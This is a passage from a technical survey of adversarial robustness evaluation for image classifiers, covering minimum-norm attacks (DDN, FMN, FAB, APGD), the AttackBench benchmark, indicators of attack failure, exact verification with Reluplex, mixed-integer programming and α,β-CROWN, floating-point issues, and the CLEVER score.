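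Even there, the result depended on the budget. At 16/255, attacks with an approximate gradient sometimes did better than attacks with the true one, which suggests that masking increases as images move further from normal data. This fits the view in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) that gradient masking is a matter of degree and that researchers should measure how much of it a model has. The result also means that the robustness curve from a single attack can be fairly accurate at small budgets but too high at large ones.

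## AttackBench and the quality of attacks

An attack's search method, settings and implementation all affect how far it overshoots the true smallest distance. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations under equal conditions. Two implementations of the same attack scored 65 points apart on a 100-point scale.

### Separating direction from length

The Carlini and Wagner attack spends much of its effort looking for the constant c that weighs misclassification against the size of the change. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran it on MNIST and found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the digit. Their own ℓ2 attack, DDN, has no such constant. It starts with no perturbation and an allowed length ε of 1, then repeats four steps:

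1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the true label's probability falls, and rescale it to a fixed length.
2. Add it to the current perturbation, which gives a new direction.
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current image already fools the classifier, and by 1 + γ if it does not.
4. Stretch or shrink the perturbation to length exactly ε, and clip the pixels to their valid range.

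The attack returns the shortest successful perturbation it found. Near the boundary, ε tends to alternate between rising and falling. Each such pair of steps multiplies it by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ², so the length slowly decreases. Softmax gradients grow sharply near the boundary, but the rescaling prevents this from affecting the length of the steps. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took less than 10 minutes and the Carlini and Wagner attack took more than 35 hours.

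### FMN step by step

FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack of Pintor and colleagues, extends this idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It uses the lead of the true label over its strongest rival, measured in logits:

$$L(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}f_j(x)$$

L is negative when the classifier is wrong. Each round first updates the budget ε and then the perturbation δ. The budget update has three cases:

- If the search has not found an error yet, FMN estimates the remaining distance with the formula for linear classifiers and sets ε = ‖δ‖_p + L/‖∇L‖_q, where ℓq is the dual norm.
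- If the current image is correctly classified but an earlier one was not, the budget is probably only slightly too small, and FMN multiplies it by 1 + γ.
- If the current image is misclassified, FMN multiplies ε by 1 − γ, or lowers it to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

To update δ, FMN takes a step of length α against the gradient of L. If the result is larger than ε, FMN projects it back to the allowed size. In ℓ∞ that means clipping each entry to between −ε and ε, in ℓ2 shortening the whole perturbation, and in ℓ0 keeping only the ε largest entries. Last, it clips the pixels. Both step sizes shrink over the K rounds on a cosine schedule, shown here for γ:

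$$\gamma_k=\gamma_K+\tfrac12(\gamma_0-\gamma_K)\left(1+\cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\right)$$

The parabola used earlier to test DeepFool shows how this works. Here L = x₂ − x₁², the starting point is (0.5, 1), distances are in ℓ2, and we ignore the pixel range. The nearest boundary point is about (0.88, 0.78), at distance 0.442. At the start, L is 0.75 and its gradient is (−1, 1), which has length 1.41, so the first budget is 0.75/1.41 = 0.530. The run below uses hand-picked step sizes, with α falling from 0.5 to 0.1 and γ from 0.10 to 0.03.

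| Round | Budget ε | Size of δ | New point | L | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.530 | 0.500 | (0.85, 0.65) | −0.08 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.477 | 0.477 | (0.87, 0.70) | −0.06 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.439 | 0.439 | (0.86, 0.75) | 0.01 | right |
| 4 | 0.461 | 0.461 | (0.88, 0.74) | −0.04 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.447 | (0.88, 0.76) | −0.01 | wrong |

After five rounds the estimate is about 1% too high. DeepFool would stop after its first step, at 0.54 including its 2% overshoot, because the label has already changed there. In round 1, DDN would instead have stretched the perturbation from 0.500 to the full 0.530. Pintor and colleagues dropped this stretching because it hinders the search in other norms, especially those that favour changing few entries.

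FMN can still settle on the wrong part of the boundary. From (0, 1), it misses the nearest boundary point, as DeepFool did. One remedy is to start the search from an image of another class, which FMN first moves close to the boundary with a ten-step binary search.

### FAB

Like DeepFool, Croce and Hein's attack FAB approximates the boundary near the current point x_i by a hyperplane. Let P(x) be the point on that hyperplane nearest to x among valid images. DeepFool ignores the pixel range when it projects and clips afterwards, which can pull the point off the hyperplane again. FAB solves the projection with the range included, and it projects both the current point and the original image x_0:

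$$x_{i+1}=(1-a)\,P(x_i)+a\,P(x_0),\qquad a=\min\left(\frac{d_i}{d_i+d_0},\,a_{\max}\right)$$

Here d_i and d_0 are the distances of x_i and x_0 from the hyperplane. Both projections lie on the hyperplane, so the mixture does too, but the second term draws it towards the original image. The cap a_max keeps this pull weak, because the approximation was made at x_i and may be poor further away. FAB also overshoots slightly to cross the boundary sooner. Whenever it finds a misclassified point, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there. A final search along the line to the original shrinks the smallest perturbation found.

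FAB has no step size to tune. It uses only ratios of logit differences to their gradients, so multiplying every logit by 100, roughly as distillation did, would not change its path. But it needs gradients for every rival label. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with ten labels, one version of FAB used 361 forward passes, which compute answers, and about 1,620 backward passes, which compute gradients. DDN used 1,000 of each.

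### Searching over budgets

APGD, also by Croce and Hein, follows the gradient within a fixed budget and shortens its steps when progress stalls. Each run shows only whether the attack found an error within that budget, so Cinà and colleagues run it at a series of budgets to get a minimum distance. They start at 100 in ℓ0, 10 in ℓ1, 1 in ℓ2 and 1/255 in ℓ∞, then halve the budget after a success or double it after a failure. Once they have both a success and a failure, they bisect the interval between those two budgets, for ten runs in all.

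Suppose an image has an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 and the attack succeeds at every budget above that. The runs at 1 and 0.5 succeed and the run at 0.25 fails. Seven bisections then narrow the interval between 0.25 and 0.5 to a width of about 0.002, and the smallest successful budget is 0.301.

The true distance can be smaller than the lower end of that interval. If the run at 0.25 failed only because the attack was weak, the search never tries a smaller budget afterwards, and the estimate stays above 0.25 however close the nearest error is. Ten runs also have to share the computation that a minimum-norm attack can use for a single search. APGD still does very well under these conditions.

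### How AttackBench scores an attack

Papers that introduce a new attack usually show it beating older ones, but they use different models, settings and amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues tried to remove these differences. They collected 102 implementations of about 20 attacks from six software libraries and the attacks' original code: 6 for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 networks with the full test set, and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks with 5,000 photographs. One network for each dataset has no defence. The paper gives a total of 815 experiments, but the runs it lists add up to 650.

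Every attack used its default settings and could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. After the limit, it returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example seen during the attack.

The score compares areas under robustness curves. Let ρ_a(ε) be the robust accuracy that attack a leaves at budget ε, and let ρ be the accuracy on unaltered images. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found, and treat these minima as the results of an imaginary best attack, written a*. The budget at which a* brings robust accuracy to zero is ε₀. The optimality of attack a on one network is:

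$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{a^*}},\qquad A_a=\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

The product ρε₀ is the area that would remain if an attack found nothing. The numerator is therefore the area that attack a removes, and the denominator is the area that the imaginary best attack removes. Since the area under the curve is the average of the distances, each cut off at ε₀, the formula reduces to a sum over the correctly classified images:

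$$\xi_a=\frac{\sum_i\max(\varepsilon_0-d_i^{\,a},\,0)}{\sum_i(\varepsilon_0-d_i^{\,*})}$$

Here d_i^a is the distance that attack a found for image i, and d_i* is the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for that image. The table gives invented results for three attacks on four correctly classified images.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
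| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | none | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area under curve up to 1.0 | 0.575 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Optimality | 94% | 78% | 67% | 100% |

The largest of the best distances is 1.0, so ε₀ = 1.0 and the full area is 1. Attack A removes 0.425 of this area and the imaginary attack removes 0.45, so attack A scores 0.425/0.45, or 94%. Its poor result on image 4 does not lower its score, because every distance beyond ε₀ counts as ε₀. Attack C scores 67% even though it found no error for image 3.

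A single very robust image can also make the attacks' scores more similar. If all three attacks had found a distance of 10 for image 4 and the results on the other three images were unchanged, ε₀ would be 10, and A and B would score 99.7% and 98.6%. An attack can therefore score near 100% even when its distances are not close to the best ones.

### Results by norm

The final score, global optimality, is the average over the networks for one dataset. These are the three best attacks in each norm:

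| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3%, VFGA 80.2% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5%, VFGA 71.2% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD-ℓ1 90.9%, FMN 90.4% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3%, APGDt 94.8% |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9%, APGDt 92.2% | DDN 98.6%, APGDt 98.1%, BIM 97.3% |
| ℓ∞ | APGDt 97.6%, APGD 97.5%, BIM 94.6% | APGDt 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2%, FMN 98.2% |

APGDt aims APGD at several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result, and APGD-ℓ1 adapts APGD to the ℓ1 norm. BIM, an early fixed-budget attack from 2016, takes many small gradient steps. PDPGD and VFGA are minimum-norm attacks, and VFGA saves time by stopping early.

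The gap between the top two attacks is widest in ℓ0, where σ-zero leads FMN by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on ImageNet. The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient because it jumps from one whole number to the next, so σ-zero replaces it with a smooth approximation. In the other norms, the top two attacks are within about 2.5 points of each other, and the choice between them may depend on running time. DDN and APGD tie in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, but APGD took 2.5 times as long in the listed runs.

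Nearly all the leading attacks rescale or project the gradient, so that its size does not determine the length of the step, and none of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step size. Cinà and colleagues consider these the most important features of a good attack. Their evidence is that the best attacks tend to share these features. They did not test the effect of adding or removing each feature in otherwise identical attacks.

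The averages hide large differences between networks. These are the ℓ2 scores of four attacks on the five CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | DDN | APGD | FAB | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0% | 97.9% | 96.9% | 67.2% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 81.1% | 86.1% | 57.6% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 97.9% | 96.6% | 97.4% | 27.1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 83.2% | 92.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
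| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.6% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 50.0% |

DDN and APGD tie because of k-winners-take-all, a defence that works by masking gradients. DDN scores higher than APGD on the other four networks but almost ten points lower on this one. FAB does well on the other networks but scores very poorly here, although Croce and Hein presented it as robust to gradient masking. FAB is unaffected by the scale of the logits, which helps against a saturated softmax, but it relies on a linear approximation, which is of little use if the gradient at one point gives no information about the surroundings.

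The people who ran the benchmark also had a stake in its results. Cinà is the first author of σ-zero and Rony of DDN, and Rony also co-wrote AdvLib, a library whose implementations rank highly. The cap of 2,000 passes allows 1,000 gradient steps, the usual number in the papers that introduced DDN and FMN. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten most versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack to fit this cap. The ranking therefore applies to this amount of computation, and a slower attack might do better with more. The code is public, so others can check the results or add attacks.

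### One attack, several programs

On CIFAR-10, APGD in ℓ1 scores 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in ART, a widely used library. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of starting points, which is five random points at each budget in ART and one in the original. The extra starts use up the 2,000 passes at the first few budgets, so the search never reaches the smaller ones. ART's version therefore makes poor use of limited computation, though it is not necessarily a weak attack at any one budget.

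On ImageNet, the original APGD code did badly instead, scoring 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, against 95.9% and 97% for AdvLib's version. The original used a cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib's used one based on ratios of logit differences. This may explain the gap, but the paper reports no run that changed only the loss. The paper's main table also contradicts the ℓ2 scores by listing similar results for the two versions.

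In TorchAttacks, another library, APGD stopped after one forward pass when it received images in batches, and it found no errors beyond the images that the network already misclassified. When it received one image at a time in ℓ∞, it scored 98.5%, about as well as the best versions. The appendix gives the failed batch runs scores of 56% to 71%, although the formula would give zero, so the published scores of attacks that often fail should be read with caution.

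Other programs crashed. TorchAttacks' DeepFool and the ℓ0 version of FMN in the library Foolbox can stop with an error partway through a batch. The original code of BB, an attack that follows the boundary from a misclassified starting point, crashes unless every image in the batch has such a starting point.

### What tuning changes

AttackBench uses each attack's default settings, but choosing better ones can lower the estimate considerably. Pintor and colleagues tested this on FMN by varying its starting point and the initial sizes of its two steps. They compared the best result for each image over a dozen runs with the result of one setting chosen for all images. The table gives median distances for two networks.

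| Norm | MNIST, best of many runs | MNIST, one setting | CIFAR-10, best of many runs | CIFAR-10, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 5 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| ℓ1 | 1.96 | 4.99 | 3.04 | 4.28 |
| ℓ2 | 0.94 | 1.56 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.404 | 0.408 | 0.032 | 0.034 |

The MNIST network comes from a certified defence, and the CIFAR-10 network from adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks. The settings hardly matter in ℓ∞, but in ℓ0 and ℓ1 on the MNIST network, using one setting for all images raises the median distance by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Some of the gain from choosing settings for each image comes from trying a dozen times, which would help any attack that can end at different points. BB was even more sensitive to its settings, and its median ℓ1 distance on the same network rose from 5.44 to 46.99.

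### Errors that the whole pool misses

Optimality compares an attack with the best results in the pool, and the true minimum distance may be lower. Suppose image 3 in the invented table really has a minimum distance of 0.1, which all three attacks missed. Attack A would still get 94%, but it would get 74% if it were compared with the true minimum distances.

A large pool makes this less likely, but the 102 implementations are not independent, because many are copies of the same attacks and all of them use gradients. Pintor and colleagues observe that most attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together. The reference is therefore least reliable on networks with masked gradients.

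No single attack reached 100% in any norm, so for every attack, another found a smaller perturbation on some images. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image therefore gives a lower estimate than running only the highest-scoring one. Cinà and colleagues conclude that people testing new defences should use attacks other than the usual ones.

### Checks for a failing attack

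An attack that scores well on a benchmark may still fail on a new model. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways in which gradient-based attacks fail and provides an automatic test for each. Written evaluation guidelines already existed, but later work found that 13 defences published after them had again been evaluated wrongly.

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
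|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty step with a smooth approximation |
| Noisy gradient | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random draws |
| Discarded success | The search passed through an adversarial example, but its last point is not one | Return the best point instead of the last |
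| Unfinished search | The best loss so far was still falling in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Wrong target | The result fools the simplified model used for the search but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the search |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on size | Change the loss |

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues test for the first two failures on a few images before running the attack, since either would make a full run pointless. To detect noise, they draw 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the image. After the attack, they check for the next three failures and rerun the attack on the affected images. They run the last test only if the attack still fails and the earlier checks don't explain why. They count a search as unfinished if the loss fell during the last ten steps by at least 1% of its whole range over the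 run.

The standard projected-gradient attack in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks) could discard a successful example it had already found, and this flaw had gone unnoticed. AttackBench's wrapper corrects it by saving the best example. Someone who runs one of these implementations without such a wrapper can therefore get worse results than its AttackBench score suggests.

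When the perturbation size is unlimited, the allowed images include correctly recognised pictures of every other class, so errors certainly exist and an attack that finds none has failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends this check, and AttackBench records every attack's success rate at unlimited size. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, Foolbox's version of the ℓ2 BB attack raised the share of misclassified images only from 5.2% to 5.4%.

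An attack that passes the test may still greatly overestimate the distances. On the k-winners-take-all network, Foolbox's DeepFool fooled the classifier on every image, but its perturbations were so much larger than necessary that its ℓ2 optimality was only 0.9%. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues likewise caution that a stronger attack may exist even when a run shows no warning signs, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

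## Exact minimum distances on a small digit classifier

Comparing attacks with one another cannot show how far all of them overshoot the true minimum distance. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured the overshoot on one very small network by computing the exact minimum. They used Reluplex, a verifier, which is a program that either proves that a network has a given property or produces an input that violates it.

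### Turning a network into linear constraints

In a ReLU network, only the ReLU units are non-linear. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and passes on max(z, 0), so there are two cases:

- The unit is active: z ≥ 0 and the output equals z.
- The unit is inactive: z ≤ 0 and the output is 0.

Once every unit has a fixed case, the whole network is a linear function. The limits on the input are linear too. An ℓ∞ radius r means each pixel stays within r of its original value, and the pixel range adds two more inequalities per pixel. The target label is chosen if its logit is at least as large as every other logit. Checking whether an adversarial example exists within r then means solving a set of linear equations and inequalities, which standard linear programming software can do quickly.

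Take an invented network with one pixel x, two hidden units and two labels:

$$h_1=\max(x-0.4,\,0),\qquad h_2=\max(0.4-x,\,0),\qquad \text{lead}=0.4-h_1-4h_2$$

The lead is the true label's logit minus the other label's. The original image has x = 0.5, where the lead is 0.3.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Possible pixel values | Lead | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0.4 | 0.8 − x | x ≥ 0.8 |
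| inactive | active | x ≤ 0.4 | 4x − 1.2 | x ≤ 0.3 |
| both active or both inactive | | x = 0.4 | 0.4 | none |

The nearest error to x = 0.5 is at x = 0.3, a distance of 0.2. A gradient attack starting at x = 0.5 would miss it. The lead falls there as x increases, so the attack would move right and stop at x = 0.8, a distance of 0.3.

Each hidden unit has two cases, so the digit classifier's 72 hidden units give 2⁷² combinations, or about 5 × 10²¹, far too many to try in turn. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The extended algorithm stores each unit's input and output as separate variables, which may temporarily violate the ReLU rule, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times.

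The algorithm also keeps narrowing the range of values that each variable can take. If a unit's input can only be positive, the unit is always active and needs no split. In tests on networks with 300 units, the algorithm often needed to split only about 10% of them.

### Closing in on the minimum

If Reluplex finishes for a given radius, it returns either "UNSAT" or "SAT". "UNSAT" means that no input within the radius gets the target label, so the radius is a lower bound on the minimum distance. "SAT" comes with an adversarial example within the radius, so the radius is an upper bound.

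Binary search turns these answers into a distance. It starts with zero as the lower bound and the size of a known adversarial example as the upper bound, then repeatedly tests the midpoint. For the invented network, the gradient attack supplies a first upper bound of 0.3:

| Query | Radius tested | Answer | Minimum lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | no error | 0.15 and 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.225 | error | 0.15 and 0.225 |
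| 3 | 0.1875 | no error | 0.1875 and 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.2063 | error | 0.1875 and 0.2063 |
| 5 | 0.1969 | no error | 0.1969 and 0.2063 |

After nine queries the interval is less than 0.001 wide, and the search returns its upper end, 0.2004. Carlini and colleagues stopped at the same width, so their "exact" distances are accurate to within 0.001.

They also searched in ℓ1, which was slower. The starting distances were larger, so the search needed more queries (13 from a distance of 7.6, compared with 6 from 0.042). Each query was also harder because Reluplex had no built-in absolute value. They wrote |v| as ReLU(2v) − v, which adds a unit for each of the 784 pixels to a network with only 72.

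### How close the attack came

The MNIST network had three hidden layers of 24 units each and classified 97% of digits correctly. Carlini and colleagues also trained a second version with adversarial training, following *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They picked ten test images arbitrarily and searched for the smallest change to each image that would produce each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 90 searches per network and norm. Each search started from an adversarial example found by the Carlini and Wagner attack.

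Many searches ran out of time. These are the averages for those that finished:

| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Attack's distance | Minimum distance | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

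In ℓ∞ the attack was about 12% from the optimum on average for both networks. Carlini and colleagues take this as evidence that gradient attacks are close to optimal. They disregard the 35% gap in ℓ1 because only six searches finished.

Errors on individual images were often larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, even on a network this small. The attack missed the true minimum because gradient descent settled in a local minimum, as in the invented example. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image a small step towards the known optimum, gradient descent found that optimum. Random first steps did not help much, which suggests that restarting the attack from random points would not have closed the gap.

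The attack's errors also clustered by image. For one digit, a 9, the true minimum distances on the adversarially trained network were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found. An untargeted evaluation, which uses the easiest of the nine target labels, would not correct this error because it affects all nine.

All this concerns one attack on a network with informative gradients. With masked gradients, the overshoot could be far larger.

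### What adversarial training changed

For distillation, most of the measured gain came from the attack's failure. Here it is possible to separate the two parts of the measured distance. In ℓ∞, 35 searches finished on both networks, with these averages:

| | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack's distance | 0.042 | 0.180 | 0.138 |
| True minimum | 0.039 | 0.165 | 0.126 |
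| Excess left by the attack | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.012 |

About nine-tenths of the measured increase was real. The mean minimum distance rose by a factor of 4.2, and no future attack can undo that for these images on these two networks. (Carlini and colleagues also describe the change as an improvement of 423%, but 0.165 is 423% of 0.039, so the increase is 323%.)

The defence did not help everywhere. In 7 of the 35 cases the minimum distance fell, by 12.8% on average.

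The 35 cases are mostly images that were already close to an error, not a random sample of the 90. A case counts only if the search finished on the ordinary network, and there it timed out on 52 of the 90. The attack's distance averaged 0.042 for the 38 that finished and about 0.078 for the 52 that did not, with the second figure calculated from the published averages.

This probably exaggerates the gain. Adversarial training raised the attack's mean distance by a factor of 4.3 on the 35 cases but only 3.5 on all 90. Carlini and colleagues also give averages for all 90 cases, using the smallest distance found so far wherever a search didn't finish. These averages rise from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3. That factor may be somewhat too low, because most of the unfinished searches were on the ordinary network and their distances are only upper bounds. If those distances were 12% too high,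 as the attack's were in the finished searches, the factor would be about 3.6. The improvement is large by all of these measures, but it is proven only for the 35 cases, which come from at most ten images.

Distant errors should take longer to find, because a larger radius lets more units switch between active and inactive. When Katz and colleagues tested one input of an aircraft-control network, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and about four hours at 0.1. Yet the adversarially trained digit classifier was easier to verify even though its minimum distances were larger. Carlini and colleagues suspected that fewer of its units switched between the original image and the adversarial example, but they found no significant difference and left the result unexplained.

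### Why exact computation is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete by turning a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. One ReLU unit is enough to evaluate the example clause:

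$$1-\max\big(0,\;1-(a+b+(1-c))\big)$$

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these results, so with n clauses it reaches n only if every clause is true. Since pixels can take values between 0 and 1, the construction adds a few units that rule out inputs not close to 0 or 1.

A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches n would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm does. Checking a proposed counterexample only requires running the network once, so the problem is in NP. The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how long a verifier needs for a typical trained network. Verifiers have become much faster since 2017.

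### Mixed-integer programming, relaxation, and branch and bound

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace Reluplex's treatment of cases with an on/off variable for each uncertain unit. Suppose a unit's input z must lie between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the unit is always active, and if u ≤ 0 it is always inactive, so neither needs a new variable. Otherwise, its output v has to satisfy:

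$$v\ge z,\qquad v\ge 0,\qquad v\le z-l(1-a),\qquad v\le u\,a,\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

Setting a = 1 forces v = z, and a = 0 forces v = 0. General-purpose software for mixed-integer programs, which combine ordinary variables with whole-number ones, can then minimise the size of the change directly or check a fixed radius.

Much of the speed comes from finding good values for l and u. Tjeng and colleagues start with simple interval arithmetic and use slower linear programs only for units whose case is still uncertain. They also compute the bounds only over the allowed changes to the given image. Without that restriction, the average time per image on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

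The method found minimum distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex and could also check fixed budgets on networks with over 100,000 ReLU units. For one MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. The resulting robust accuracy, 95.62%, was the first exact figure for an MNIST classifier under ℓ∞ perturbations.

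Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 gives a linear relaxation, which is much easier to solve. The relaxed network can do everything the real network can, plus some things it cannot. With l = −1 and u = 1, for example, a real unit with input 0 outputs 0, but the relaxed unit can output anything up to 0.5. If the relaxed network makes no error within a radius, this proves that the real one makes none either. An error in the relaxed network may not exist in the real one, so finding one doesn't settle whether the real network makes an error within that radius.

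Branch and bound combines the relaxation with the splitting of cases:

1. Solve the relaxed problem, and stop if it proves that there is no error.
2. Otherwise, pick an uncertain unit and create two subproblems, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.
3. Relax each subproblem again. The relaxation is now tighter because that unit is exact.
4. Continue until every subproblem has a proof or one of them yields a real adversarial example.

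With enough time, the procedure answers every question about a ReLU network. With a time limit, it leaves some undecided.

The verifier α,β-CROWN follows this scheme but avoids solving a linear program at each step. It passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, which a graphics processor can do for many subproblems at once. The α part tightens these bounds by adjusting their slopes with gradient ascent, and the β part builds the split decisions into the bounds. For smaller networks, the verifier can switch to mixed-integer programming.

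### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 verifiers on networks for many purposes, and α,β-CROWN came first. One set of tests uses the same 45 aircraft networks as the Reluplex paper. Three tools answered all 186 questions about them, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to check just one of the properties, and it timed out on four networks. Four tools in the competition also solved all 100 random 3-SAT problems, which were written as networks.

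Image classifiers are harder. These are α,β-CROWN's results on four sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Transformers have more kinds of non-linear operation than ReLU networks, and the small ones here were harder than residual networks fifty times their size. VGG16 is by far the largest network, but some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to change. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the other three sets and left out images that a simpler method could verify, so the tool can probably handle a larger share of all images than the table shows.

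One competitor, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. No other tool reported more than 123, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest. The question set leaves out nearly all images with known adversarial examples, so it is unlikely to expose a false proof.

Each contest question has a fixed radius. Finding a minimum distance takes a series of such questions, and the later ones have radii close to the minimum, where proofs tend to be slowest. A tool that answers 80% of questions at one radius would therefore probably find the minimum distance for a smaller share of images.

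Even robust accuracy at a single budget is often known only as a range. In one set of tests on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions and left 2,994 undecided. The worst case was a wide CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The tool proved 60.28% of the test images robust and timed out on 14.33%, so the true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%.

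### Proofs over real numbers and networks that round

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In the 32-bit format, for example, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and a proof about the exact network may not hold for the one that runs.

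Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, show that an attacker can exploit floating-point rounding errors. For an already trained network, they efficiently found inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a complete verifier, which should always reach the right answer given enough time. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier, which relies on approximations, return wrong results. They conclude that a reliable verifier has to account for rounding both in the network and in its own calculations.

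Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It checks the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of the simplex method and recomputes its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee correct answers, so the minimum distances for the digit classifier are not strictly guaranteed either.

Rounding matters most where two logits are almost equal. This particularly affects minimum distances, because the closest adversarial example always lies on the decision boundary. The 2026 contest needed a rule for such cases, so the organisers ran every claimed counterexample through one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.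 Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that very close to the boundary, whether a counterexample is valid can still depend on the software that runs the network.

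## The CLEVER score, an estimated lower bound

Exact minimum distances are infeasible to compute for most large image classifiers, so researchers have looked for lower bounds that take less computation. One approach uses a Lipschitz constant, here the fastest rate at which the gap between two logits can change as the input changes. CLEVER, short for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness", estimates this rate from random samples. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) presented it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* as the first robustness score that needs no attack and works on any neural network classifier, including large ones for ImageNet.

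### From a rate of change to a distance

Let c be the label that the network chooses for an image x, and let g_j = f_c − f_j be its lead over another label j. If this lead cannot change by more than L_j per unit of input change, a change of size s leaves a lead of at least g_j(x) − L_j·s. Label j therefore cannot overtake c until s reaches g_j(x)/L_j. For a correctly classified image, the smallest of these ratios is a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distance:

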